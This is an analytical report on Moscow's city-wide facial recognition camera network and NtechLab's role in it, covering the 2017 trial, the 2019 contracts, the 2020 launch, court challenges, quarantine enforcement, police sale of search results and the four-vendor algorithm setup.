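# NtechLab and Moscow's city-wide facial recognition camera network

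## 2012 to 2018: the city's cameras, NtechLab's software and the first trial

A department of Moscow's city government runs one of the world's largest networks of public surveillance cameras. Since 2017 the city has used live facial recognition on part of that network. Software compares faces in the live video with police lists of wanted people and alerts officers immediately. The network existed before NtechLab, a Moscow company that first became known for an app called FindFace. NtechLab supplied the software for the 2017 trial and later won a contract for the city-wide launch of January 2020.

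### The camera network

That department is the Department of Information Technology (DIT), which also buys the network's software. Artem Ermolaev headed it until September 2018, when the Mayor of Moscow released him for another job by the decree *О Ермолаеве А.В.* (2018). Most of what is publicly known about the trial comes from interviews he gave in 2017.

The sociologist Dmitry Serebrennikov, in *Gaze Ex Machina* (2023), traces Moscow's "Safe City" camera programme back to at least 2006. Officers on a Russian police forum complained in those years that the cameras in such systems gave poor pictures and that there was nobody to watch the screens. In 2012 the city began sending video to a single storage and processing centre, which kept it for five days. A Bloomberg News report, which the Star Tribune ran as *Moscow to deploy facial-recognition technology* (2017), said the network had 170,000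 cameras and held about 20 million hours of video at any one time. These figures are consistent, since 170,000 cameras recording around the clock for five days produce 20.4 million hours. Other reports from the same autumn put the number of cameras at 160,000.

The cameras cover the entrances of about 95% of the city's apartment buildings. Others are in schools and kindergartens, parks, underpasses, stadiums, bus stations and the stations of the Moscow Central Circle, an urban railway, according to *In Moscow, the face recognition system will work through CCTV cameras*, Tech in Japan's translation of a Russian news item. About 16,000 people had access in 2017, including police officers and state and municipal staff. Ermolaev told Tech.co, in *How Closed Circuit TV and Artificial Intelligence Are Making Moscow Safer*, that each of them had an individual level of permission and that the city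 audited every request. City officials also used the video to check, for example, whether contractors had collected the rubbish on time.

This report distinguishes between network cameras and connected cameras, which press reports often confuse. A network camera is any camera that sends video to the city's system. A connected camera is a network camera whose video is also processed by facial recognition software. Tech.co reported in 2017 that Moscow had finished deploying a 160,000-camera system with facial recognition, but the same article quoted Ermolaev as saying that only some of the cameras were active. The 160,000 were network cameras, of which at most a few thousand were connected.

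### NtechLab and FindFace

Artem Kukharenko founded NtechLab in 2015 and later brought in Alexander Kabakov as co-founder, according to The Interpreter's *New Russian Facial-Recognition Tech May Fight Crime But It's Already Misused Against Opposition* (2017). In February 2016 the company released FindFace, an app that let users photograph a stranger, upload the picture and see similar-looking profile photos from VK, Russia's largest social network. A video from the time presented the app as a revolution in dating, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. In the same video, Kukharenko said he wanted an algorithm "that could work efficiently with CCTV cameras".

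Newspapers usually credited the app with 70% accuracy. Slides that NTechLab presented in 2016 show that this meant the right person was among the top ten results a little over 70% of the time in a search of more than 300 million VK photos. That is impressive for a search engine, but it doesn't mean the app could correctly name a person 70% of the time.

Some users used the app to identify and expose women who had appeared in pornography, matching faces from film frames to the women's VK profiles. *Moscow to Weave AI Face Recognition into Its Urban Surveillance Net* (Bendett, 2019) summarises an interview with the state news agency RIA Novosti in which Kukharenko later conceded the harassment, but said that any technology attracts misuse and that the benefits outweighed the harm. In June 2018 NtechLab announced that it would close FindFace to private users and concentrate on products for governments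 and companies, according to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*. The company kept the FindFace name for its security software.

### How live recognition works

The software detects faces in a frame of video and crops them out. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of labelled photographs, then turns each crop into a face template, which is a list of numbers computed so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The system compares this template with a watchlist of templates made from police photographs of wanted people, and computes a similarity score for each. If the best score reaches the similarity threshold, the system alerts a police officer, who must decide whether this is the wanted person and whether to make a stop.

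Someone has to choose that threshold. A low one produces false matches, in which strangers who resemble a wanted person set off alerts. Raising it reduces these errors, but the system then misses wanted people when the camera catches them from the side or in bad light.

Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017) define both errors in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, a report on a contest that the US standards institute NIST ran for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return somebody at or above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to return them at or above the threshold. The contest set the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and compared the algorithms' miss rates. The search faces came from surveillance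 video of people on an aircraft boarding ramp, and the list held 691,282 portraits. The lowest miss rate was 20.4%.

A false match rate of one in 1,000 can still produce far more false matches than correct ones. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist, a system with those error rates would find about eight of the ten and raise about 100 false matches. The rates come from a 2017 contest, not from measurements in Moscow, and a much shorter watchlist makes the task easier. But the problem arises wherever almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the list, which is why Grother and colleagues consider a high threshold imperative in such uses.

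Retrospective search, unlike live matching, shows where a person has already been. Alexey Tsessarsky, the head of NtechLab's competitor IVA Cognitive, explained the procedure in the interview that Bendett summarises. The software extracts faces from all connected cameras and keeps them for a time. An officer then loads one photograph, the system lists which cameras recorded that face and when, and the officer can use the list to reconstruct a route. The system must therefore keep the faces of everybody who passes, whereas a live system can in principle discard a template as soon as it fails to match. Kukharenko expected the city to destroy the images after analysis, but a retrospective search works only while the city still has them. In 2017 the city kept video for five days.

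### Early test results

NtechLab became known through MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark that opened in September 2015. Each algorithm had to find a second photo of a given person in a gallery that also contained a million photos of other people. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues report in *The MegaFace Benchmark* that NtechLab's larger model ranked the right photo first in 73.30% of searches on a set of celebrity pictures, against 70.49% for Google's FaceNet. NtechLab had trained its model on about 18 million photos, while Google had used more than 500 million. On a set of photos with large age differences, FaceNet did better, scoring 74.59% to NtechLab's 52.71%. Children's faces account for some of that difficulty, but the weakness still matters for police work because photos on a wanted list may be many years old.

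The trade press overstated the win. Identity Week's *Russian startup wins US face recognition competition* reported that NtechLab had beaten more than 100 competing solutions. More than 100 groups had registered, but only five delivered results in time for the paper.

NtechLab won two of the three prizes in the IARPA contest, which drew 16 entries. One was for verification, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, its algorithm wrongly rejected 22% of true pairs, well ahead of the runner-up, the Chinese company Yitu. Grother and colleagues remark that this error rate would be intolerable for a door lock, but the pictures were press photographs of people not posing for a biometric system. The other prize was for speed, with the algorithm taking about 590 microseconds to search the 691,282 portraits on a single processor core.

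The prize NtechLab did not win, for identification accuracy, went to Yitu. That test used surveillance video and a strict threshold, and was the closest to what Moscow wanted to do. NtechLab's algorithm ranked the right person first more often than Yitu's did, but with scores too low to pass the threshold. On this data, NtechLab's algorithm was therefore better for an investigator reading through a list of candidates, while Yitu's was better for a system that raises alerts on its own. The report appeared in November 2017, when the Moscow trial was already well under way, so the prizes cannot explain why the city had picked NtechLab.

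Rankings like these change quickly. By May 2017 another Russian company, Vocord, led the MegaFace celebrity test with over 91%, according to the Skolkovo Foundation's *Vocord keeps title of world's best face recognition algorithm in latest ranking* (2017). In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it held first place in most scenarios of NIST's current identification test, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

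### The 2017 trial

Serebrennikov writes that the city had experimented with facial recognition since the first stages of its "smart city" programme in 2012–2015, and that the plan took its final form in 2017, when City Hall signed a contract with NtechLab for real-time recognition. The DIT announced the project in late September 2017. Tests had been running for close to a year by then, according to The Verge's *Moscow says its new facial recognition CCTV has already led to six arrests*, and Ermolaev described the project as "somewhere between" testing and finished.

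The DIT advertised a small result. It had connected the system to the federal list of wanted criminals for two months, and in that time police arrested six people who had evaded them for several years. According to the DIT's press release, as quoted by Tech in Japan, police had found and detained "more than 50%" of the offenders they searched for with the algorithms. If both figures describe the same trial, police were looking for at most eleven people, far fewer than are on a federal wanted list. The percentage must therefore refer to a small selected group or to a different exercise, and in either case it does not measure what share of the wanted people who walked past a connected camera the system identified.

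Ermolaev would not give The Verge an accuracy figure for NtechLab's software on the city's video. Some months earlier, in December 2016, he had told another outlet that recognising 60–70% of faces under street conditions was extremely difficult and that 30% was "already cosmic". He gave no count of false matches either, so it is unclear whether the six arrests came from ten alerts or ten thousand.

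It is also unclear how much of the trial used live recognition. Ermolaev described "several ways" of using the software. Sometimes it automatically compared faces in the video with police mugshots, and sometimes his staff took a screenshot from a camera and fed it into the software by hand. He suggested the system scanned several thousand faces a day. With a few thousand cameras active, that comes to one or two faces per camera per day, which cannot be right for cameras running continuously at busy places. Either he was counting something narrower, such as individual searches, or most of the cameras were idle most of the time. Serebrennikov's interviews with people involved point to another reason for the modest results. The city's progress with the technology did not mean the police used it, and the interior ministry and City Hall took a long time to agree on a design.

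Reports differ on the trial's size. The DIT's release listed more than 3,000 connected cameras, at airports, railway stations, stadiums and similar places. The Bell reported 1,500 cameras in 2017, mainly on streets. Biometric Update's *Moscow police piloting AR glasses with Ntechlab facial recognition tech*, a February 2019 article on a DIT test of glasses with NtechLab software, also gives the figure 1,500. Police told the newspaper Vedomosti about a test of 1,000 cameras in residential courtyards that began in August 2017 and had led to the capture of 90 people by June 2019, or about four a month (The Moscow Times, 2019).

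These counts may measure different things. Ermolaev told The Verge that the DIT could change which cameras scanned for faces on the fly, towards areas with more crime or places where a suspect was likely to appear. If limited processing capacity moved around the city in this way, the total would depend on the month and on whether one counted all the cameras ever connected or only those connected at once. I tentatively favour the DIT's number for September 2017 because the DIT ran the system. Even that number is less than 2% of the network.

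The DIT said it stopped there because of the cost. Upkeep of the network already cost about 5 billion rubles ($86 million) a year, Ermolaev told Bloomberg in the report that the Star Tribune printed, and facial recognition on all 170,000 cameras would have tripled that. The extra 10 billion rubles is roughly 59,000 rubles, or $1,000, per camera per year, twice what the camera cost to run without it. The IARPA measurements suggest that such costs depend more on the number of cameras than on the length of the watchlist. NtechLab's fast algorithm needed 361 milliseconds to turn a face into a template but well under one millisecond to search the whole gallery, and every additional camera brings a stream of new faces to process.

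### The protest of 12 June 2017

According to The Bell, the 1,500-camera experiment was mainly for security at mass protests, and the city first used it this way on 12 June 2017, at demonstrations led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Serebrennikov says the first test run was at the Confederations Cup, a football tournament that Russia hosted the same month. The two dates are only days apart, and in both accounts the city used the system at large events before the two-month trial that the DIT publicised.

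After the protest an anonymous blogger published photographs and personal data of participants. This did not require the city's cameras, because anybody could still use FindFace at that time to match a photograph of a marcher with a VK profile. The Interpreter describes an anonymous pro-government website, Jesuismaidan, whose owners boasted of identifying demonstrators with FindFace. The site carried a video about marchers on 12 June, and its pictures came at least partly from activists and state media. NtechLab's technology therefore probably helped to expose protesters in 2017 through the public app, but there is no evidence that video from the city's network leaked.

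Mikhail Ivanov, then NtechLab's chief executive, told The Bell that the government did not ask the company to analyse data on protesters, and that the video streams and databases did not belong to NtechLab. The second claim is consistent with everything the DIT described, and it means that the company could not vouch for what the police did with the software. Arrests of protesters with the help of the cameras were documented only in later years.

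### The 2018 World Cup

The system came closer to its later form during the football World Cup, which Russia hosted in June and July 2018. Police officers carried smartphones that alerted them when a camera matched a face with a wanted notice. The Bell cites a police figure of 180 wanted people. The Moscow Times reported a year later that City Hall had counted 152 detentions at public events in Moscow since March 2018, a period that includes the whole tournament. The police figure can be right only if it includes other host cities, or people whom the system identified but the police did not detain.

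Other claims from the tournament have less evidence behind them. Bendett repeats the claim that NtechLab's software "supposedly" uncovered property theft and prevented other crimes, but cites no case or police figure. The 95% accuracy that The Bell quotes comes from a company representative, who did not tie it to any test. It is far higher than Ermolaev's 30%, but the representative was talking about identifying people from photographs and Ermolaev about street cameras.

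Shortly before the tournament, a widely reported facial recognition pilot in the Moscow metro led to 42 arrests in a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Arrests 42 Suspects Using New Facial Recognition Technology in Metro Stations* (2018). The system held about 50,000 photographs of wanted suspects. No one has shown that it used NtechLab's software. The official who described the pilot was a vice president of Sberbank, the state-owned bank, which had bought 25% of NtechLab's main Russian rival, VisionLabs, in 2017, as The Moscow Times (2019) later noted. By June 2019, the reported rate for the metro had fallen to up to ten people a month.

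## 2019 to 2020: the contracts and the city-wide launch

On 30 May 2019 the mayor of Moscow, Sergei Sobyanin, told President Vladimir Putin that the city would soon announce a competition for a facial recognition system with more than 200,000 cameras. The city would build it with the Interior Ministry, and Sobyanin expected only Chinese systems to rival it, according to TASS's *Moscow to create large-scale facial recognition system, mayor says*. The Moscow Times reported that the city had some 167,000 network cameras at the time and officially planned to have almost 175,000 by the end of the year, fewer than the new system would use.

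Eduard Lysenko, who headed the DIT by then, set a lower target in an interview in MISIS's *Moscow’s CIO Confirms 105,000 Facial Recognition Cameras And Huawei 5G Plans* (2019). The department was running recognition on 1,500 video streams and wanted to reach 105,000 that year, which he said would include every camera in a public area. The 1,500 streams were half the DIT's count for September 2017, so the pilot had not grown since then. Lysenko credited it with catching 80 people at the World Cup: 12 on the federal wanted list, eight pickpockets and 60 banned fans. The higher police figure of 180 seems to cover all eleven host cities, judging by *Russia Is Building One of the World’s Largest Facial Recognition Networks* (Light, 2019).

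### The purchases

The Sitronics order became public on 6 September 2019, after a summer of protests over the authorities' refusal to register opposition candidates for the city council election. Tens of thousands of people had demonstrated, and police had detained more than 2,000 of them. *Moscow Plans Face-ID Camera Network for Opposition Protests* (Khrennikov, 2019) cites the state procurement site for a contract worth 260 million rubles ($3.9 million) with Sitronics, a subsidiary of the conglomerate Sistema. Sitronics was to help design a system that would link the city's separate CCTV systems to one data centre and allow live monitoring, including by facial recognition. Constant monitoring of crowds was new, and the DIT's deputy head, Alexander Gorbatko, told the newspaper Vedomosti that most existing cameras faced apartment entrances or stood on rooftops, too far away to pick out one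 person in a crowd.

The Moscow Times' *Moscow to Deploy Facial-Recognition Tech at Rallies* (2019) called the same order a purchase of facial recognition technology and said Sitronics would install cameras along protest routes. But according to Gorbatko, recognition would come only once the system was permanently in place. The money therefore seems to have paid for design and video, not recognition software.

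Sitronics also had to find out by the end of the year whether Russian law allowed facial recognition, and to draft a law if it did not. Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer at the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, pointed this out to Sherwin and Barysheva (2019), in *Russian court rejects facial recognition technology ban*. The DIT, which had been using the technology for two years, told the same reporters that it already had the necessary legal basis.

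Maxima Telecom, which runs the free public Wi-Fi in Moscow and St Petersburg, won the contract for the servers in the second half of 2019 for 1.15 billion rubles ($18 million), according to a Kommersant figure cited by The Moscow Times (2019). The Moscow Times also reported that a security failure at Maxima had exposed the data of at least 12 million Wi-Fi users the year before.

One equipment contract on the procurement site lists 258 servers and 16 Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics processors, according to ABC News' *How Russia is using facial recognition to police its coronavirus lockdown*. This may well be Maxima's contract. If it covered all the computing for 105,000 cameras, each server handled about 400 of them and each graphics processor more than 6,500, so ordinary processors probably did most of the computation. The developers said they had designed the system to need little computing power.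 Total spending on hardware was at least 3.3 billion rubles, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2020).

The recognition software was the last part of the system the city bought, and the least expensive. Reuters reported that the city awarded a "small software contract" in December 2019. The contract documents gave a starting price of 200 million rubles, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world’s largest*. The final price is not public, but NtechLab told Forbes that it would receive $3.2 million, or "at least" that much in the excerpt that Predictive Analytics World reprinted. The starting price is also about $3.2 million at 62 rubles to the dollar, the rate Biometric Update used for the hardware, so NtechLab probably won the contract at or very near that price.

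| Supplier | Task | Sum in rubles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitronics | System design, including the monitoring of mass gatherings | 260 million | Khrennikov |
| Maxima Telecom | Servers | 1.15 billion | The Moscow Times |
| NtechLab | Recognition software | 200 million (starting price) | Biometric Update |
| Hardware in total | Servers and other equipment | At least 3.3 billion | The Moscow Times |

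Adding up the table would probably count some money twice. The 3.3 billion rubles for hardware probably includes Maxima's 1.15 billion for servers, and it may include any cameras that Sitronics bought. NtechLab's fee should be separate. The total is about 3.8 billion rubles if the hardware figure includes Maxima's contract, or 4.9 billion if it doesn't, and NtechLab's share is 4% to 5%. The city also budgeted 7.5 billion rubles for video surveillance and 6 billion for data centres in 2019, and much of the spending in the table may have come out of those budgets.

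The hardware cost a one-time average of about 31,000 rubles for each of the 105,000 cameras. In 2017 the DIT had expected recognition to add roughly 59,000 rubles per camera every year. The 31,000-ruble figure leaves out electricity, data lines and staff, but either recognition had still become much cheaper or the first estimate had been too high.

### What NtechLab delivered

An NtechLab representative told the news site Lenta.ru that the company's software detects faces in the video, compares them with a watchlist and notifies the police of matches. NtechLab said it had developed the technology from scratch instead of licensing the core of FindFace Security, its standard product, and that the technology could run on hundreds of thousands of cameras at once.

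Some of the standard product was still in use. NtechLab's chief executive, Alex Minin, told The Verge that "dedicated police officers" received alerts on phones with the FindFace Security app, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow rolls out live facial recognition system* (2020). At most, then, "from scratch" describes the software on the city's servers. ABC News reports that alerts went to a police command centre. Both accounts could be true if the centre and the officers on the street both received alerts.

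NtechLab was the lead developer, but it did not own the cameras, and the city kept the option of using other companies' algorithms. The DIT had bought temporary licences from VisionLabs and Tevian. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, owned 12.5% of NtechLab, according to Light.

### The launch

Sobyanin announced in January 2020 that the system had been working on a large scale since the first of the month. Minin called it the largest live facial recognition project in the world, but said there might be larger systems for searching recorded video. Nobody could check his claim. Leonid Kovachich, a technology analyst who follows China, had told Light a few months earlier that no one really knew how many Chinese cameras were connected to recognition software.

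Moscow published no official count of connected cameras at the launch. Forbes reported several tens of thousands, Biometric Update up to 175,000, and The Moscow Times' *Coronavirus Outbreak Is Major Test for Russia's Facial Recognition Network* (2020) almost 200,000. The two higher figures probably include all cameras in the network, not only those with facial recognition. In February Mikhail Golovin, the DIT's head of video surveillance, said that recognition was operating on 105,000 cameras. AFP's *For Moscow's quarantined, 100,000 cameras are watching* (Loguinova-Yakovleva, 24 March 2020) reported that about 100,000 of 170,000 cameras were connected and that the city would soon connect the rest.

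Golovin's figure is the best of these because it comes from the department that ran the system. But it is the same as the target Lysenko announced in 2019, so it may be the number of cameras the system was designed to cover rather than the number working. In December, Meduza's *As Moscow’s facial recognition system activates, journalists find access to it* (2019) put the number of connected cameras at about 3,000. A jump to 105,000 within weeks is possible, since the software worked with ordinary cameras that were already installed and the city mainly had to add computing power.

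### Popova's lawsuits

Alena Popova, a lawyer and women's rights activist, sued the DIT and the Moscow police in October 2019. Police had detained her in April 2018 during a solo protest outside the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, and a court had fined her 20,000 rubles. *The Advent of Facial Recognition* (Semivolos, 2023) reports that the evidence against her included stills from a video in which her face had been magnified 32 times. Popova concluded that the police had used facial recognition on her.

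The DIT replied that officers had identified her on the spot. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), which supports her case, also reports that police detained her on the spot, so the department may well have been right. A magnified still proves only that a camera filmed her, not that software recognised her.

Her claim went well beyond her own arrest. She asked the Savyolovsky District Court to prohibit facial recognition in the city's video surveillance system and to have her biometric data deleted. "These are just cameras," a DIT official told the court, according to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*. The defendants said the city also used the cameras to find uncleared snow, overfilled bins and broken swings. Judge Marina Ivanova dismissed the suit on 6 November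 2019, and the Moscow City Court upheld the decision on 30 January 2020.

The DIT's main legal argument was that its video is not personal data. The department stores pictures without names. When the software matches a face with a wanted person's, the DIT sends the match to the police, and only the police know that person's name. The department concluded that it never identifies anybody, so the rules on biometric data, including the need for written consent, do not apply to it. The courts agreed. According to Semivolos, they held that the algorithm finds similarities between mathematical vectors and that this is not identification.

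NtechLab also distinguished between matching faces and identifying people. Its representative told Lenta.ru that only law enforcement officers make the final decision on a person's identity. Minin told AFP that passport details and phone numbers were stored in separate databases from the camera images, and that only the police could link the two.

This reasoning assumes that a person is identified only when somebody attaches a name. Russian law at the time defined biometric personal data more broadly, as information on physical characteristics that "could be used" to identify a person, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a judgment against Russia in another protester's case. A face template fits that definition because its only purpose is to identify people. The city had a stronger defence in the same law, which waived consent in cases covered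 by legislation on security, counterterrorism and police investigations. Some Russian scholars also defend the rulings by pointing to the Civil Code, which allows the use of a person's picture without consent if it was taken in a place open to the public. Semivolos objects that this exception covers practically every public space in Moscow.

Activists were also worried about who would be on the watchlist. In August 2018, police at the Sportivnaya metro station had stopped Mikhail Aksel, a member of a small opposition party, and told him the station's security system had identified him as a wanted criminal. Light reports that the profile on their screen showed no charges or case number, only that an officer of the Interior Ministry's Center for Combating Extremism had added his name. The police let him go after a phone call. According to Sherwin and Barysheva, when Aksel later asked the police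 to delete him from the database, they told him this was impossible.

In January 2020, Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov brought a lawsuit, her second, over the use of facial recognition at protests. Both had attended an authorised rally on 29 September 2019, along with at least 20,000 other people. They said everyone had to walk through metal detectors with cameras at eye level. They asked the Tverskoy District Court to ban facial recognition at rallies and order the stored data deleted, according to Amnesty International (2020).

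The evidence that the city had used the technology was better this time. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev, said a DIT representative confirmed in court that the department had used facial recognition at the rally (Human Rights Watch, 2020). This account comes from the city's opponents in the case, but it is far more specific than the mayor's office's general denial that it used the technology to monitor the opposition.

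The court ended the case on 3 March 2020. Koroteyev told Reuters that the court had found no violation of privacy and that the ruling left people with "no legal defenses" against facial recognition. The order that Semivolos cites terminated the proceedings, which is formally different from rejecting a claim on its merits, but it still left the plaintiffs with no remedy. In July they complained to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the use of the technology at an opposition rally violated their privacy and freedom of assembly and discriminated against them for their political views.

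### Enforcing the quarantine

On 21 February 2020 Sobyanin announced that the city was also using the cameras and facial recognition to check whether people were keeping to the two-week coronavirus quarantine, which then applied to about 2,500 people in Russia, according to Meduza's *Moscow government uses new facial recognition system to enforce coronavirus quarantine* (2020). He cited the case of a Chinese woman, which Meduza and AFP reported differently. Meduza wrote that the cameras caught the woman, whom a laboratory had wrongly diagnosed, meeting a friend in the hospital yard, while AFP wrote that they filmed her quarantined flatmate meeting a friend outside. The authorities also traced the woman's taxi driver and, according to AFP, gathered the contacts of more than 600 neighbours. Officials could have done much of this by watching recordings, so the case is weak evidence for live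 facial recognition.

Vladimir Bykovsky, who worked at a patent firm, flew into Moscow from South Korea in early March, and medics at the airport photographed him three times. A few days into his quarantine, he took out his rubbish. He told ABC News that the police rang his doorbell half an hour later and said the camera at his building's entrance had spotted him and the system had alerted them. Darbinyan said that, as far as Roskomsvoboda knew, the authorities automatically added everyone they ordered into quarantine to the watchlist.

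On 18 March Moscow's police chief, Oleg Baranov, said the system had identified 200 people breaking quarantine, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The authorities later put the number at several hundred. They did not say how many alerts had been wrong or how many violators the cameras had missed. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned that repeating the official claims amounted to "doing marketing for them".

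Minin told AFP that the algorithm's error rate was 1 in 15 million, but did not cite a test. If this is the chance that two different people's faces match, comparing a million passers-by with a watchlist of 2,500 people would still produce about 170 false matches, because it involves 2.5 billion comparisons. Judging the algorithm's accuracy also requires knowing the share of listed people it misses at the same similarity threshold.

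For the same reason, each template added to the watchlist increases the chance, at a fixed threshold, that the system will match a stranger to somebody on the list. Kostas Perifanos, an independent AI researcher, told The Moscow Times that searching for a much larger part of the population should not seriously affect accuracy. The city could have reduced the risk of false matches by comparing faces from each entrance camera only with those of the building's quarantined residents, but it is not known whether it did.

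Masks also made recognition harder. Minin and NtechLab's co-founder Kukharenko both said that the software worked with up to 40% of the face covered. Kukharenko told ABC News that the software relied on the area around the eyes, but claimed only that it "largely" worked with masks.

When Moscow ordered all its residents to stay at home in late March, it still used facial recognition checks only to look for people who had tested positive or whom the authorities considered high-risk. For infected people recovering at home, the city turned to a phone app called Social Monitoring. Goode (2020), in *Russia and Digital Surveillance in the Wake of COVID-19*, writes that Moscow finally abandoned plans for widespread facial recognition and handed out smartphones with the app preinstalled. Programmers found that an early version relied on facial recognition from an Estonian provider and stored users'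 photos with a cloud company in Germany, though the city denied using foreign servers. Goode concludes that the pandemic exposed the limits of Russia's digital surveillance. This seems right for Moscow's cameras, since they could catch someone at their front door but the city needed another tool to keep track of patients at home.

### The sale of Anna Kuznetsova's movements

Outsiders could buy the system's results even before the launch. In December 2019 Andrey Kaganskikh, a journalist at the news outlet MBKh Media, found sellers on internet forums who offered live access to any of the city's cameras, with the past five days of video, for tens of dollars, according to The Moscow Times' *For Sale* (2019). Others sold searches by photograph for about $40 to $70, which Kaganskikh said law enforcement officers carried out. He ordered a search for himself and received around 200 stills of men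 who looked like him, but none of him. He thought this was because few cameras were connected at the time, and he expected a search to find him once the city had connected 100,000.

Anna Kuznetsova's experience in 2020 suggests that he was right. Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old paralegal, volunteered for a Roskomsvoboda investigation of leaks from the camera network. She answered an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 rubles ($200) and sent a photograph of herself. Nobody asked why she wanted the results. Two days later, Bacchi reports, the seller sent her a list of addresses where cameras had supposedly recorded her over the previous month. The list came with 79 stills, each marked with a time and place. Her lawyer, Ekaterina Abashina, said that the recurring addresses clearly showed where Kuznetsova lived and worked, and her daily habits.

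Bacchi writes that the 79 stills positively identified Kuznetsova. Human Rights Watch (2020) describes the data as coming from 79 cameras and says that 71% of the results were correct. If each camera supplied one still, about 56 showed Kuznetsova and 23 showed somebody else, so an investigator who trusted the whole list would have placed her at about 23 spots where she had not been. This is one of the few results from the Moscow system that somebody could check, because Kuznetsova knew where she had been. But it is one search for one person, and a retrospective search that lists likely candidates will contain more errors than live alerts with a high threshold.

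The month of data also seems to conflict with the DIT's statement that it deletes video within five days unless the police or a member of the public asks for the footage. The simplest explanation is that the system kept extracted faces longer than the video itself. Some of the data may also have come from metro cameras, since federal rules required the metro to store security data for at least 30 days.

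The DIT answered, as it had in Popova's case, that its recordings contained only images and no personal data. Yet a photograph had been enough to obtain a month of Kuznetsova's movements, even though the images had no names attached. NtechLab had given assurances that only the police could match faces with people, but the suspected sellers were police officers. After Kuznetsova's case became public, the authorities investigated two officers for abuse of office and violation of privacy. The DIT said that reports of illegal access were rare and that it passed them on for investigation. Roskomsvoboda counted at least seven Moscow residents whose data sellers had offered online that year. It also found that officers received access to the recognition data through web links that they could easily share.

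Kuznetsova sued the DIT on 16 September 2020, asking for damages and a halt to facial recognition in Moscow until there were clear rules for its use. Popova's petition for a nationwide ban had gathered more than 100,000 signatures, but in a poll that August by the Levada Centre, an independent pollster, about half of Muscovites approved of the technology.

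## 2021 to 2023: four companies' algorithms on the same cameras

NtechLab was never the city's only supplier of recognition software. Biometric Update reported that by the launch in January 2020 the DIT had also bought temporary licences from VisionLabs and Tevian. In *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a Reuters investigation from March 2023, Masri reported that VisionLabs executive Anton Nazarkin said Moscow had used the company's algorithm since the 2018 World Cup. Nazarkin would not name the third party through which VisionLabs supplied it. If he is right, the World Cup arrests that NtechLab advertises as its own success came from a system that used at least two companies' algorithms.

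In 2022, the BBC Russian Service found the full list of suppliers in four contracts published by Elektronnaya Moskva, a company under the mayor's office, for technical support and maintenance of the city's video analytics. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* names the four products as NtechLab's algorithm, Tevian's FaceSDK, VisionLabs' Luna Platform and Kipod, from the Belarusian company Synesis. The system started with three algorithms, and the city added Kipod later. The mayor's office also named the other three suppliers to the BBC, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab considering Asia HQ in Thailand* (2022).

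The contracts were worth nearly 800 million rubles ($13.4 million) over two years. Novaya Gazeta Europe does not give the split, but an even one would be about 200 million rubles per algorithm, roughly the starting price of NtechLab's contract for the launch. The city awarded all four contracts without competition. There may be a legitimate reason for this, since usually only a developer or its reseller can maintain a closed algorithm. Much less is known about the more important competition, over which algorithms got into the system.

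### Tevian, VisionLabs and Synesis

Graduates of Moscow State University founded Tevian in 2010. The company told the surveillance trade publication IPVM that it did not work with end customers, according to IPVM's 2021 investigation *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*.

VisionLabs began in Russia and has its headquarters in the Netherlands. A subsidiary of the mobile operator MTS bought it in 2021. MTS's majority owner is the conglomerate Sistema, whose subsidiary Sitronics had won the 2019 contract to help design Moscow's system. Sistema was therefore involved in both the system's design and one of its four algorithms, although the city was already using VisionLabs when MTS bought it.

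Synesis, which makes Kipod, was the most controversial choice. Belarusian security forces used Kipod to identify and track activists during the 2020 protests, and the European Union and Britain sanctioned the company in December 2020. Synesis called the accusations "absurd". Moscow was still paying for Kipod's maintenance in 2022. ICT.Moscow's *Intelligent video surveillance cloud platform*, an entry in a technology catalogue supported by the city government, describes Kipod mainly as a tool for searching recorded video using a photograph or a facial composite.

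IPVM found that all three Russian suppliers had developed or marketed functions that classify faces by ethnicity, though neither IPVM nor Reuters could confirm that Russian police used them. NtechLab replied that the function helped it avoid bias and that no client had ever included it in a project. VisionLabs said it had sold no licences for its version. Tevian did not know which of its partners used the function it supplied.

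On 27 August 2021, the Moscow government called for bids to upgrade the software with which police search the stored faces and video. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) reports that the city planned to expand the search filters, with gender, age and race as examples, and to let officers find people who often appear with a target. The plan shows that the city was interested in a race filter, though it doesn't prove that any of the four companies delivered one.

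The same upgrade was to include silhouette recognition, which tracks people by height, build and clothing when their faces are not visible. A February 2023 Wired article, reprinted by cur.at, quotes Artem Zinnatullin, a software engineer and critic of NtechLab, as saying the company sold the city such a product in June 2022. NtechLab may therefore have supplied more of the system than its share of the face matching.

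### How the city combines the results

The DIT told the BBC that all four suppliers' algorithms process every video stream at the same time, and that "a special formula" then combines their results into one.

ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System*, last updated in April 2023, reports that the four algorithms share a single detector, the program that crops faces out of the video, and that each makes its own face templates from the same crops. Different companies' templates are generally not interchangeable, so the system presumably needs four templates for each wanted person and computes four for each passer-by. Matching therefore takes far more computing power than it would with one supplier. In return, the city expects higher accuracy, and it can presumably drop a supplier without shutting the system down.

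The DIT has not published the formula. The system might raise an alert when any of the four algorithms finds a match, which would catch the largest number of wanted people but also include the false matches of all four. It might instead require several algorithms to agree, which would produce fewer false matches but miss more wanted people. The formula could also be a weighted average of the four similarity scores, with more weight for whichever algorithm has done best on the city's video.

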